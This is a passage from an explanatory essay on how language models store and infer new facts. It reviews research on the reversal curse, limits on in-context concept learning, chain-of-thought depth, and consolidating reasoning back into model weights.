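The researchers also kept the early and middle layers fixed during fine-tuning, so the model had to store people's cities in the late layers. It recalled the cities perfectly, but the correct language now had an average rank of 6.50. The model could state each person's city, but the parts that map cities to languages could no longer use it, which a test of recall alone would not have shown.

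A model may not always take the steps in this order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined GPT-J and Llama 3 on questions that need several facts, and reports cases where the final answer can be read from the activations at an earlier layer than the facts that should lead to it. Feng and colleagues show that location matters for a new fact. But Balesni and colleagues put both of their invented facts in suitable layers without success, so location can't be the only factor.

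Feng and colleagues think a model develops extractive structures when it trains on a consequence of a fact it has already learned, because using the stored fact is then the easiest way to predict the consequence. They tested this with two made-up relations, "dax" and "wug". Each city has its own animal, so if John Doe daxes Tokyo, he wugs the tiger. The model learned 80 facts about who daxes which city and the 80 matching facts about animals. If the city facts came first, or the two sets were mixed, the model could later learn that a new person daxes Tokyo and infer that this person wugs the tiger. It could not make this inference if the animal facts came first, although it had learned all 160 facts equally well.

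This result matters for models that might revise themselves, because what a model can infer from a new fact depends on its earlier training, and even on the order of that training. The result also suggests why reversal is so hard. John Doe's name retrieves Tokyo, but a question about who lives in Tokyo does not contain his name, so the upstream components lack the input they need to retrieve him.

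### Association and entailment

In the dax experiment, the model learned that Tokyo goes with the tiger from a few people who had both, without being told so directly. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models infer real consequences in the same way, and that this is also why they make things up. If a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris, it infers that Raul speaks French. If it learns instead that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, it infers that Raul does too.

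They tested five open models on real and invented pairings, giving the second half of the pair for only a fifth of the people. With real cities and languages, the right answer's average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13, where 0 is best. With invented pairings, such as sports with kinds of music, it was usually below 2, the average for guessing among the five possible answers of the right kind. Some results were well below 2, such as 0.17 for OLMo 7B on sport and music, but others were so close to 2, or above it, that the model had learned little or nothing.

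Calling this hallucination seems slightly harsh. If the only four people you know in Paris all code in Java, you can reasonably guess that a fifth does too. But a model may output that guess as confidently as a conclusion that does follow from the facts.

Huang and colleagues explain the effect by comparing two versions of a one-layer transformer. One stores certain weights as a single matrix, and the other stores them as two matrices that it multiplies together, as real transformers do. Both versions can represent the same things, and both learned the training facts perfectly, but only the version with two matrices could infer anything about Raul.

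The difference comes from which solution training prefers among those that fit the data. In a small example, a table has rows for Alice and Raul and columns for "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". Training requires a 1 in three of the cells and leaves Raul's French as an unknown number *t*. Training a single matrix tends toward the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which here is 3 + *t*², so *t* becomes 0 and the model does not infer that Raul speaks French. Training two matrices that are multiplied together tends toward the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few shared patterns can generate the whole table. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 when *t* is 0 but only 2 when *t* is 1, because Raul's row is then a copy of Alice's. The model therefore infers that Raul speaks French. The calculation would be the same if living in Paris had nothing to do with speaking French.

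Huang and colleagues also show that one example per city is enough for the right answer to beat every wrong one in their model. The margin is at least √(*m*/*k*) or 1, whichever is smaller, where *m* is the number of people per city whose language appears in training and *k* is the number whose language does not. With *m* = 1 and *k* = 3, the margin is at least about 0.58.

The same preference can overcome the reversal curse. Ma and colleagues added sentences to the training data that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These force the model to link each name to itself, and the solution with the smallest nuclear norm then links Bob back to Alice. In practice, a pre-trained model with a billion weights got up to 50% of reverse questions right, compared with almost none without the added sentences. This fits reasonably well with what Coda-Forno and colleagues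 found, because Alice is now the answer to something in training, though never to a question about Bob. The proof that the solution links Bob to Alice assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so the model must have learned elsewhere what reversing the relation means.

None of this explains why some old knowledge supports new learning better than other old knowledge. Mehri and Schütze studied this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (October 2026) by giving new labels to things that models already knew. For example, they randomly assigned an animal to each continent, with the crab going to Europe. They taught a model the animals for many places, such as the crab for Paris, but never mentioned continents. Then they asked the model which animal goes with Munich, which was not among the places it had been taught.

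They did this for 70 relations in 11 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. Before the fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activations. The probe's accuracy predicted whether the model would label new cases correctly, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. The model's accuracy in stating the original fact was a worse predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. Most of that correlation arose because facts that models recall well also tend to be easy for a probe to read.

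Mehri and Schütze call a fact active if it supports this kind of learning, and inert if the model can recall it but not build on it. Their evidence is mostly correlational, because they did not test whether making a fact easier to read improves learning. The models' mistakes are consistent with that evidence, though. When a model gave Munich the wrong animal, the continent linked to that animal was more often in the probe's top three guesses than in the model's own.

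### Which consequences to expect

Suppose the developers now train a model on many sentences stating that tavrium is toxic. If a user asks whether to drink from a tavrium cup, the model will probably answer no, because it only has to combine the new fact with what it learned in pre-training. The pre-training data included many toxic substances and warnings about them, so the model should already be able to infer a warning from the fact that something is toxic.

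If the user asks which alloy is toxic, the same model may well fail to name tavrium, unless some of the training sentences put the name after the description. This inference is no harder logically, but the update trained the model to produce "toxic" after "tavrium" and did little to make it more likely to produce "tavrium" in any context.

Suppose the developers also teach the model, in separate documents, that a certain brand of flask contains tavrium. If someone asks whether the flask is safe and the model has to answer without writing anything out first, it must use one new fact to look up another. The models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance at this. If the model can first write "this flask contains tavrium", it will probably answer correctly.

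Training spreads a new fact along whatever connections the model already has or can easily form. Some of these connections match real consequences of the fact, but many consequences have no such connection, and some connections reflect only coincidences in the training data. For example, if most of the training sentences happen to describe tavrium from Wales, the model may start to describe other Welsh metals as suspect too.

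## Can a model learn a new concept from its context while its weights stay fixed?

A model can use new information placed in its context without being trained on it. It can often reverse or combine facts in its context that it could not reverse or combine after fine-tuning on the same sentences. This works for facts built from familiar concepts, such as alloys, cups and poison. It is less clear that it works for a whole subject whose concepts are new to the model and mostly defined in terms of one another.

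Steven Byrnes, whose distinction between information and knowledge came up earlier, thinks a model can't learn a new concept from its context while its weights stay fixed. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist. He made his fullest argument in replies to comments on his essay about continual learning, and some of the commenters argued back at length.

### Too few steps to understand

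Byrnes imagines a language model whose developers have removed linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data. Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers that turn one vector into another). The developers then put one or more textbooks on the subject in the model's context. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further. Nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it.

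He argues that a learner has to take these concepts in order. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it. Understanding this definition requires knowing what it means for a matrix to act on a vector, which requires knowing what a matrix is. Almost any sentence in the textbook connects unfamiliar concepts to each other, so a reader who knows none of them can't start just anywhere.

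A forward pass has only as many sequential steps as the model has layers, and the results of a later layer cannot return to an earlier one within the pass. If understanding eigenvectors takes more steps than that, the model cannot do it in a single pass.

It can then write a token and run again, but its weights haven't changed, so according to Byrnes it reads the textbook "with fresh eyes" and finds it as unintelligible as before. He claims that its own notes don't help either, because the books and notes together are just a longer textbook, and no textbook could explain eigenvectors to this model within a single forward pass. He therefore thinks it makes no difference whether the model writes one token or 10,000.

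A student with the same books would learn the subject in a few weeks or months. Byrnes says she can do this because her brain changes as she reads, so a sentence that made no sense to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth. If she could send her notes back to herself in the first week, they would save her little time.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists have made the limit on a single forward pass precise. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what a class of circuits called TC⁰ can compute. Each gate in such a circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The circuit can get wider for longer inputs, but the number of gates in a row stays the same. These circuits can still multiply long numbers and sort lists. They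 probably can't follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, where every swap acts on the result of the one before. (Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.)

Chain of thought removes the limit, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of written tokens grows in proportion to the length of the input, a suitable transformer can follow the cups by writing down their order after each swap. If the number can grow as any polynomial in the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks of this kind and found that writing out the steps helped most when the model had few layers.

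These theorems are about what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may never find that setting. They also don't establish how many layers a particular task needs. A model can combine eight swaps in three rounds, for example, by merging neighboring swaps into four moves, then merging those into two, and then into one. Twenty rounds would cover about a million swaps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers can learn shortcuts of this general kind. So even though students learn linear algebra in a long sequence of lessons, we can't infer from that how many layers a model would need to make sense of an eigenvector, and Byrnes doesn't give an estimate.

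GPT-1900, a language model trained only on English text from before 1900, has 26 layers, according to its model card, *GPT-1900 (D26, 22B tokens)*. If it reads a 1,000-token problem and answers immediately, the longest chain of computation from the problem to the answer is 26 layers, because the model processes all the problem's tokens in parallel. The limit would be the same for a 2,000-token problem. If the model writes 100 tokens before it answers, it makes 101 forward passes, each of which can build on the one before, so the longest chain becomes 26 × 101 = 2,626 layers.

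| Tokens written before the answer | Longest chain of layers | Most that the written tokens can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0 bits |
| 100 | 2,626 | 1,500 bits |
| 1,000 | 26,026 | 15,000 bits |

The last column comes from the vocabulary size. A choice among 32,768 tokens carries at most log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits. The 1,664 numbers the model uses to choose that token take up 26,624 bits at 16 bits each, about 1,775 times as much. Both figures are upper limits, since a predictable token carries much less than 15 bits and the 1,664 numbers probably contain a lot of repetition.

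Later tokens can still access some of the rest. At every layer, the model saves two further lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. In GPT-1900 this comes to 2 × 1,664 × 26 = 86,528 numbers per token. Later tokens can look up a key and value only at the layer that saved them. If the model finishes computing a result in layer 20, later tokens can first read it in layer 21, which leaves six layers to build on it. The model has to write the result out as text to make it available to all 26 layers.

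A comment on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* compares a chain of thought to a row of copies of the same person. Each copy hears what the last one said, thinks for perhaps a second, and repeats it to the next with one word added. This is a fair picture of the bottleneck, but it leaves out the keys and values. To include them, each copy would also need to see, at each stage of its thinking, what all the earlier copies were thinking at that same stage, but not at later ones.

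### Could the model teach itself through its notes?

Byrnes's most persistent critic agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but thought that future ones might pass. The critic argued that a model can get its results back to its early layers by writing notes and reading them. It could work out something about matrices over many layers, write a clear explanation, and then understand that explanation quickly when rereading it. Byrnes answered that the textbook presumably already contains clear explanations, and the model couldn't understand those.

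This is a good answer if the notes only restate the book, but notes can also record progress on a problem. Suppose the question is whether the vector (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The model can copy out the definition, multiply each row by the vector to get 3 both times, and observe that (3, 3) is three times (1, 1). Each line needs only arithmetic, and once the model has written (3, 3), no later forward pass has to work it out again. The model can therefore do a calculation that it couldn't do all at once. It is harder to see how notes would help it recognize that a problem about a vibrating bridge, for example, is a problem about eigenvectors, since nothing in the working shows that connection. That kind of recognition is what we usually mean by understanding a concept.

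Byrnes accepts that a model with enough context can in a trivial sense do anything, because it could follow the steps of another program without understanding what the program does. The theorems about chain of thought establish something similar, so they don't contradict Byrnes's belief that, realistically, understanding has to be in the weights. But the number of layers alone doesn't show that Byrnes is right, because a model might be able to reconstruct what it needs from its notes, a little at a time, when a problem requires it.

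The same commenter also questioned whether changing the weights is special. For the model's next token, saved keys and values can do much the same job as new weights, since both affect how the model processes what it reads. Byrnes replied that saved keys and values still give the early layers nothing from the later ones. Another commenter added that the first layer computes its keys and values from single tokens, with almost no information about the surrounding text. Byrnes's critic agreed with this and claimed only that models might manage despite it.

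Someone else in the discussion suggested letting the first layer read what the last layer had produced for the previous token. The weights would still contain nothing about matrices, as a skeptic could point out, but perhaps they only need to contain a general method of learning, while the activations hold what the model has learned. Byrnes similarly conceded that if a network carries a very large internal state from one step to the next, that state could in principle stand in for the weights of another learning system. He doesn't believe that training would find this solution in practice, or that it would run efficiently enough to be practical.

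The critic thought reinforcement learning might produce better notes. It could reward a model for writing analogies that suit its own early layers, for trying several explanations of one idea, and for noticing when an explanation hasn't worked. The critic admitted this would be quite inefficient, but pointed out that human progress in linear algebra was too.

Byrnes is unimpressed by existing attempts to make models with fixed weights learn this way. In some, researchers record a program as it gets better at a game and train a transformer to predict its moves, hoping the transformer will learn how to improve. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend take an hour to beat a difficult video game opponent, then using the friend's strategy to win in five minutes. The viewer has learned how to beat that opponent, but not how to learn. He proposed stopping the recording while the program is still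 mediocre and seeing whether the transformer goes on to surpass it. One commenter offered a graph as evidence that a transformer had done so, but later agreed that they had misread it. The critic's proposal remains untested, because it was about language models that write notes in words.

Success at ordinary tasks can't settle whether a model learns new concepts from its context either. Models can now do programming tasks that take a person eight hours, and some of this work looks like learning on the job. Byrnes says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do the same without learning anything new. Similarly, anyone can imagine a pink, fuzzy microphone falling out of a helicopter into a stadium full of bunnies by combining concepts they already have. He may be right about the programming, but if any success can be attributed to concepts from training, only a test on material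 outside the training data could show that he is wrong.

### New names in a familiar structure

Researchers can partly test this by making up names and relations that no model has seen. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave models two statements, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a relation that neither states, such as how Alice is related to Carol. They tested 11 open models in 14 settings, including family trees, age comparisons and biological networks. Models with more than about ten billion weights usually answered correctly, even when the names were random three-letter strings.

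The researchers then examined how the models kept track of who was who. They recorded a model's activations for the statements about Alice, Beth and Carol, and for a matching pair about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. They replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve". The model then treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter. If the activations at "Eve" had contained "daughter of Daisy", it should have said that Eve's mother was Daisy. The model had evidently represented a three-generation family separately from the names, and Eve had taken Beth's place in it.

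Qin and colleagues traced the links between names and places to a small share of the saved keys and values. When they altered those keys and values, the model behaved as if it had read something different, so saved activations can do some of what changed weights do. But the models mostly stored Alice's link to Beth and Beth's link to Carol separately, and combined them only when a question required it. A model that works this way has to use layers to repeat the same combination every time, much as Byrnes describes. Families are also extremely common in training data, so only the names were new.

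### Structures that a model represents but can't use

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, used relations between words that no model could have learned in training. They assigned unrelated words to random places on a grid, then gave a model a long sequence of these words in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. Once the sequence was long enough, the model's activations for the words took on the layout of the grid.

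Lepori and colleagues, whose finding of inert representations came up earlier, repeated this with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo 2 13B. One of their measures takes the average activations *h* for every pair of words *i* and *j*, and computes

Σ over neighbors ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² ÷ Σ over all pairs ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖².

This measure falls as the model's internal representations of words that are neighbors on the grid become more alike. It generally fell as the models read more, so they represented the layout.

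The researchers then asked the models to continue the walk with any word adjacent to the last one on the grid. In one version, the walk was part of the model's own answer, which it only had to continue. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens came between the last word and the model's answer. The models did well in the first version and badly in the second, although their activations matched the grid about equally well in both. Reading a longer walk didn't help. Even when the models did well, they may have made little use of the grid, because a model can continue a walk by repeating a step it has already seen.

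In a harder task, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling, the model first reads the walk and then sees several pairs of words that follow a rule. For example, the second word in each pair might be two places below the first on the grid. The model then has to apply the rule to a new word. The two words in such a pair never appear next to each other in the walk, so the model can't find the answer by repetition alone and needs the layout. On a grid of 16 words, the open models scored about 40%, and they did worse on most of the other layouts with rules of this kind.

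The models had much less trouble when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. Some then got more than 75% right on the grid of 16 words, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. When the words came up again in the example pairs, the models' activations reflected the grid less faithfully than they had during the walk. Lepori and colleagues suspect that making the new information available to earlier layers would help. This fits Byrnes's account, but they didn't test it.

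They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Some of these did far better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates. They also usually mentioned a grid of the right size when the researchers asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, but a model can say "4-by-4 grid" without being able to place any of the words on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse without its written reasoning, while Flash sometimes did better.

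These results are weaker evidence for Byrnes than they may seem. A model that can write things down could list which words are neighbors, work out a coordinate for each, and then solve the problem in the form that the Gemini models found easy. The models all knew what a grid was, so this would require long, careful bookkeeping but no new concept. The four models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

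### Representations that improve during reasoning

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied a model that had much more time to work with its new terms. They used BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. A variant called Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the rules but replaces the ordinary words with unrelated ones, so "pick up" might become "attack". The prompt explains what "attack" does, and the solver has to ignore the word's usual meaning.

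QwQ-32B, an open model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the puzzles reworded with one set of replacement words. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without this training, fell from 38% to zero. QwQ-32B wrote about 16,000 tokens per reworded puzzle, compared with 3,600 per ordinary one. It has 64 layers, so its longest chain of computation on a reworded puzzle was about a million layers.

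The researchers used 15 sets of replacement words, but left out one set, made of random strings, because QwQ recognized the puzzle behind it. At regular points in the reasoning, they averaged QwQ's activations for each action word over many puzzles, then subtracted the average for all four actions to isolate what was distinctive about each one. As the reasoning went on, the resulting patterns for the same action grew more alike across the remaining sets, until their similarity leveled off after about 7,000 tokens. QwQ had apparently come to represent what each action did in the puzzle, somewhat independently of its name.

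To test whether this helped, Kharlapenko and colleagues took patterns from 40 puzzles that QwQ had solved and blended them into its activations early in its attempts at 100 other puzzles. This would give QwQ a head start if the patterns were useful. Accuracy rose when they blended the patterns in at layer 20 or later. Patterns averaged over all the sets of words helped most, followed by patterns from the same set, and random patterns helped least. The best gains were around ten percentage points, from 33% to 43% in one case, but the average gain was smaller.

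The effects were also small in the other tests. Subtracting the refined patterns lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting mismatched ones. When the researchers overwrote the activations for the action words, patterns that matched the right actions worked better than shuffled ones. But QwQ remained reasonably accurate even when every action got the same pattern, so much of the information it used must have come from elsewhere in the text. Random patterns in the early layers also improved accuracy, presumably because they weakened the words' misleading everyday meanings. The refined representations therefore contribute to QwQ's success but seem to explain only a modest part of it.

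QwQ's base model showed almost the same changes in its activations when it read QwQ's text. This suggests that the model could already adapt to new meanings before reinforcement learning, and that the later training taught QwQ to write the long text that causes the adaptation. This gives some support to Byrnes's critic, who expected reinforcement learning to favor notes that a model can learn from. But nobody rewarded QwQ specifically for such notes, and the base model broke down when it had to continue such long texts itself.

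The representations that Lepori and colleagues found seemed useless, while those that Kharlapenko and colleagues found were useful, but these findings are compatible because the two papers tested different things. In their main tests, Lepori and colleagues asked whether models could infer a layout from a walk alone and then use it for a new task. Mystery BlocksWorld puzzles include their rules, and QwQ used thousands of tokens to apply them to a single kind of puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues transferred patterns to other puzzles and other sets of words, but always within BlocksWorld, and the researchers had to make the transfer themselves. Nobody has checked whether QwQ could use what it had worked out about "attack" in a different task later in the same context.

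### Old meanings get in the way

QwQ's accuracy varied from 5% to 47% depending on the replacement words. It did worst when the words were already related in another way, like "plant" and "harvest". Park and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the days of the week a new order. The new order appeared in the model's activations, but the usual one remained dominant. People also have to work against old ideas when they apply new ones. The students, for example, took longer over statements that contradicted their childhood view of the world.

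*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. Its experiments gave models lists of words with something in common and measured how each list changed the model's activations. A formula fitted only to lists of words with related meanings also predicted the changes fairly well for lists of words with similar spelling. The models apparently used features learned in training to judge what the words had in common, even where those features may not have helped. Context can quickly select and recombine such features, but these experiments don't show it creating features the model lacked.

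Mystery BlocksWorld also doesn't show that a model can learn a new concept from its context. QwQ's training data covered grasping and stacking objects, so it could solve the puzzle by temporarily renaming a concept it already had. The grid walks involved arbitrary relations, but a grid is a familiar concept too.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have carried out Byrnes's experiment as of October 2026. The closest work uses models trained only on old texts. Those texts can't cover computer programming, so it could serve as the new concept. Linear algebra itself could not, since mathematicians were already writing about matrices in the nineteenth century. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing talkie* that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

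*Introducing talkie*, the developers' report, describes a test in which such models saw a few short Python functions and then had to write another. They got 100 attempts at each problem. In one successful attempt, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. Its answer was the same function with a plus sign changed to a minus.

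This answer is sensible, and the model must have learned something about what the code does. But people understood ciphers, arithmetic and the idea of undoing an operation long before 1931, so the model may only have had to find the right symbol to change. *talkie web 13b base hf*, a model card for the talkie family, lists a context length of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. Byrnes's experiment would need room for a whole textbook and the model's notes.

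In related work on physics, GPT-1900's developers gave the model observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, they trained it on such problems by reinforcement learning. That training changed its weights, so the result can't show what the model could have worked out from its context alone.

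A proper version of the experiment would need two models that differ only in whether their training data included linear algebra. Both would get the textbooks, unlimited room for notes, and problems whose answers aren't in the books. If the model trained without linear algebra did nearly as well as the other, Byrnes would be wrong. If it did much worse, he would have good evidence about models of that size, but his critic could still reply that nobody had trained the model to write notes it could learn from.

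## Can conclusions reached by reasoning be trained back into the weights?

If developers train a model on the sentence "tavrium is toxic", the model may still be unable to say which alloy is toxic. If they put the same sentence in its context, it can answer easily. This difference suggests a way to make reasoning last, called consolidation. The model works out what follows from new information in its context, and the developers then train it on what it wrote.

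For tavrium, a developer would give the model the chemist's notes and ask it to write down everything that follows from them. It might write that the toxic alloy is tavrium, that people should not drink coffee from a tavrium cup, and that tomato soup in a tavrium pot is dangerous too. The developer would then train the model on these sentences and open a new chat with neither the notes nor the conclusions in it. If the model now answers correctly, and a copy trained only on the notes does not, then the reasoning has improved the model's answers even when the notes and conclusions are no longer in context.

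### Training on inferences from the context

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They built most of their datasets from invented words so that the model could not already know the facts. One dataset had a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Another had 69 syllogisms. From the premises "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", for example, the model should infer that all troff are yomp. They also reused the invented celebrities from the work on the reversal curse.

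Their richest dataset covered 110 kinds of animals and objects. It kept the structure of real knowledge but replaced the words with made-up ones, such as "gruds" for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. The facts appeared in 2,200 short articles. Some questions rephrased or reversed a fact, and others required a syllogism, such as inferring that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. In the hardest test, the category holdout, the articles stated only which larger category a category belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else about it.

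The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning on each dataset with putting the dataset in the model's context, or an eighth of it for the largest datasets. They also fine-tuned the model on the dataset plus inferences that a model had written. To get these inferences, they prompted a model to rephrase and reverse single sentences, then showed it the whole dataset and asked what followed from each document combined with the rest.

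On the celebrity questions, ordinary fine-tuning scored close to zero because the model always preferred names that had been answers in training. The model got almost everything right when it had the dataset in its context or had been trained on the added inferences. On the invented-word comparisons, having the dataset in context gave a smaller advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. On the syllogisms, ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because some valid syllogisms match simple word associations, but the model did much better with the dataset in context. Training on the added inferences gave the best results on both the comparisons and the syllogisms.

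The added inferences also helped on the animals and objects, where they often beat having the articles in the context, even though the model had drawn them from that context. The model had written the inferences out at length before training, whereas the researchers tested it in context by comparing the probabilities it gave to possible answers, with no room to reason. The category holdout stayed hard. Having the articles in the context barely helped with it, so the model presumably couldn't write many useful inferences about those categories to train on.

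An independent study found much the same with the Qwen 2.5 models. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, wrote 75 pieces of imaginary news and 375 questions about their consequences. One piece of news defined a new operation, "addiplication", as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Models fine-tuned on the news alone did much worse than models that had it in context. The researchers then had each model write its own training data. Paraphrases helped little, while questions and answers about the news helped most. In mathematics and coding, they brought the larger models almost up to the level of having the news in context. (SEAL, which the next section describes, uses a reward to teach a model to write such data.)

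These training examples have to leave out the news itself. When Park and colleagues put it before each question and answer, the models learned almost nothing. This is because the update rule changes each weight in proportion to the target minus the probability the model gives the right answer. If the model can read the news above the question, that probability may already be 98%, a difference of only 0.02. Without the news it might be 25%, a difference of 0.75. Textbooks usually define a term before using it, so a model trained on whole chapters may learn little from the later pages for the same reason.

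In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated part of the earlier work with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ordinary fine-tuning failed again. They also taught the model a second body of facts with a similar structure, but generated no inferences from it. Training on inferences from the first body gave no measurable help with the second, so the model had stored more conclusions without getting better at drawing them.

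Training the model by reinforcement learning to write out relevant facts before answering did carry over. On syllogisms, this worked about as well as putting all the facts in the context. Plain reversals remained difficult. To find the celebrity who matched a description, the model recalled one name after another, with what it knew about each, until one fit. This search often failed, and even when it succeeded, the model would have to repeat it in the next chat.

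### Checking the conclusions before training on them

A model will sometimes draw a wrong conclusion, and training will store it along with the right ones. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, proposed a method that checks for such errors. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Ideally, a model that assigns a high probability to a statement would also assign one to all its consequences, but not to anything that contradicts it.

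The method begins with a seed statement from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it. It then estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the method selects the most probable way to mark them all true or false without inconsistency. If the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false, but if it is false, the others can be either. Finally, the developers fine-tune the model on the result.

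One of the paper's seeds is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom". Suppose the model generated this statement itself and assigns it a probability of 60%. It also generates an implication, that the UK is famous for country music (30%), and a contradiction, that country music began in the American South (90%). These probabilities are invented. There are eight ways to mark the three statements true or false, and the table shows the relevant ones.

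| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Consistent? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | no | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 |
| false | false | true | yes | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252 |
| true | true | false | yes | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018 |

If the model judged each statement separately, its answers would match the first row, which is contradictory. The method rules out that row and chooses the second, so the model gives up its original claim. The method then trains the model on the statement that country music originated in the American South, and on examples that ask it to verify the other two claims, with "False" as the answer.

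If the developers supply the seed as new information, however, they fix it as true. Only the third row is then possible, so the model also learns that the UK is famous for country music. The method makes the model's beliefs consistent with each other, but if the seed is false, the model learns its false consequences too.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B. The model's accuracy in judging claims about various people and things rose from 71.7% to 83.5% after training on statements it had generated. Without the consistency check, accuracy reached only 77.5%. Training on verdicts about the seeds alone gave 80.0%, and the difference between this and 83.5% was within the variation between runs, so it is unclear how much the deductions contributed. An optional extra step kept only the inferences that the model confirmed were valid. This cut the training set from 586 statements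 to 313 but hardly changed accuracy.

### Copying the effect of a context

The methods above train on sentences that the model has written. Context distillation instead trains a model to behave as it would if it still had the context. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the goal as finding new weights θ꜀ that minimize

KL( *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*; θ) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*; θ꜀) ),

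averaged over many questions *x* about a context *c*. The first distribution comes from the original model, which has weights θ and can see the context. The second comes from a copy that can't. KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and is zero when they are identical. If the model with the chemist's notes is 90% sure that a tavrium cup is unsafe, training pushes the copy toward 90% too. This could preserve some doubt that a flat sentence in the training data would lose.

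Ordinary distillation needs a new training run for each document. Charakorn and colleagues therefore trained a second network to read a document and predict the change to the model's weights. This change is a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a typical small adapter contains 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in the full matrix. The network trained on many documents, learning to produce adapters that made the model answer as if it had each document in context. It can then produce an adapter for a new document in less than a second.

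In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in long, irrelevant text. The network was trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but its adapters let the model recall the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, about five times what the model could read directly. On ordinary reading comprehension questions, the model with an adapter achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt.

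*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same idea to a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter for a document it had not seen before, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This tests recitation, and the model received the correct preceding text at every step. The paper presents the network as a basis for further training and leaves measuring how much it helps with real tasks to later work.

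*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares consolidation with sleep, in which the human brain is thought to move recent memories into longer-term storage. It describes a model whose parts update at different speeds. During sleep, the model activates unused weights in a slower part, then trains the enlarged version of itself to imitate the smaller one. The new weights can take in recent information while the old ones stay stable. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model generates its own practice material through reinforcement learning. Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helped on tests of learning facts and of continual learning.

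*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) uses "sleep" for a different process. Before the model drops part of its context, it processes that part several more times, refining "fast weights" that hold information it will need later. More passes made the model better at reasoning about text no longer in its context. This is relevant to Byrnes's objection that a model's later layers can't pass their results back to its earlier ones, because the extra passes give the model more steps to build on what it has computed. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic tasks, though. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) considers it unclear from that work whether the process would help models trained on web text adapt to new material.

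### Forgetting

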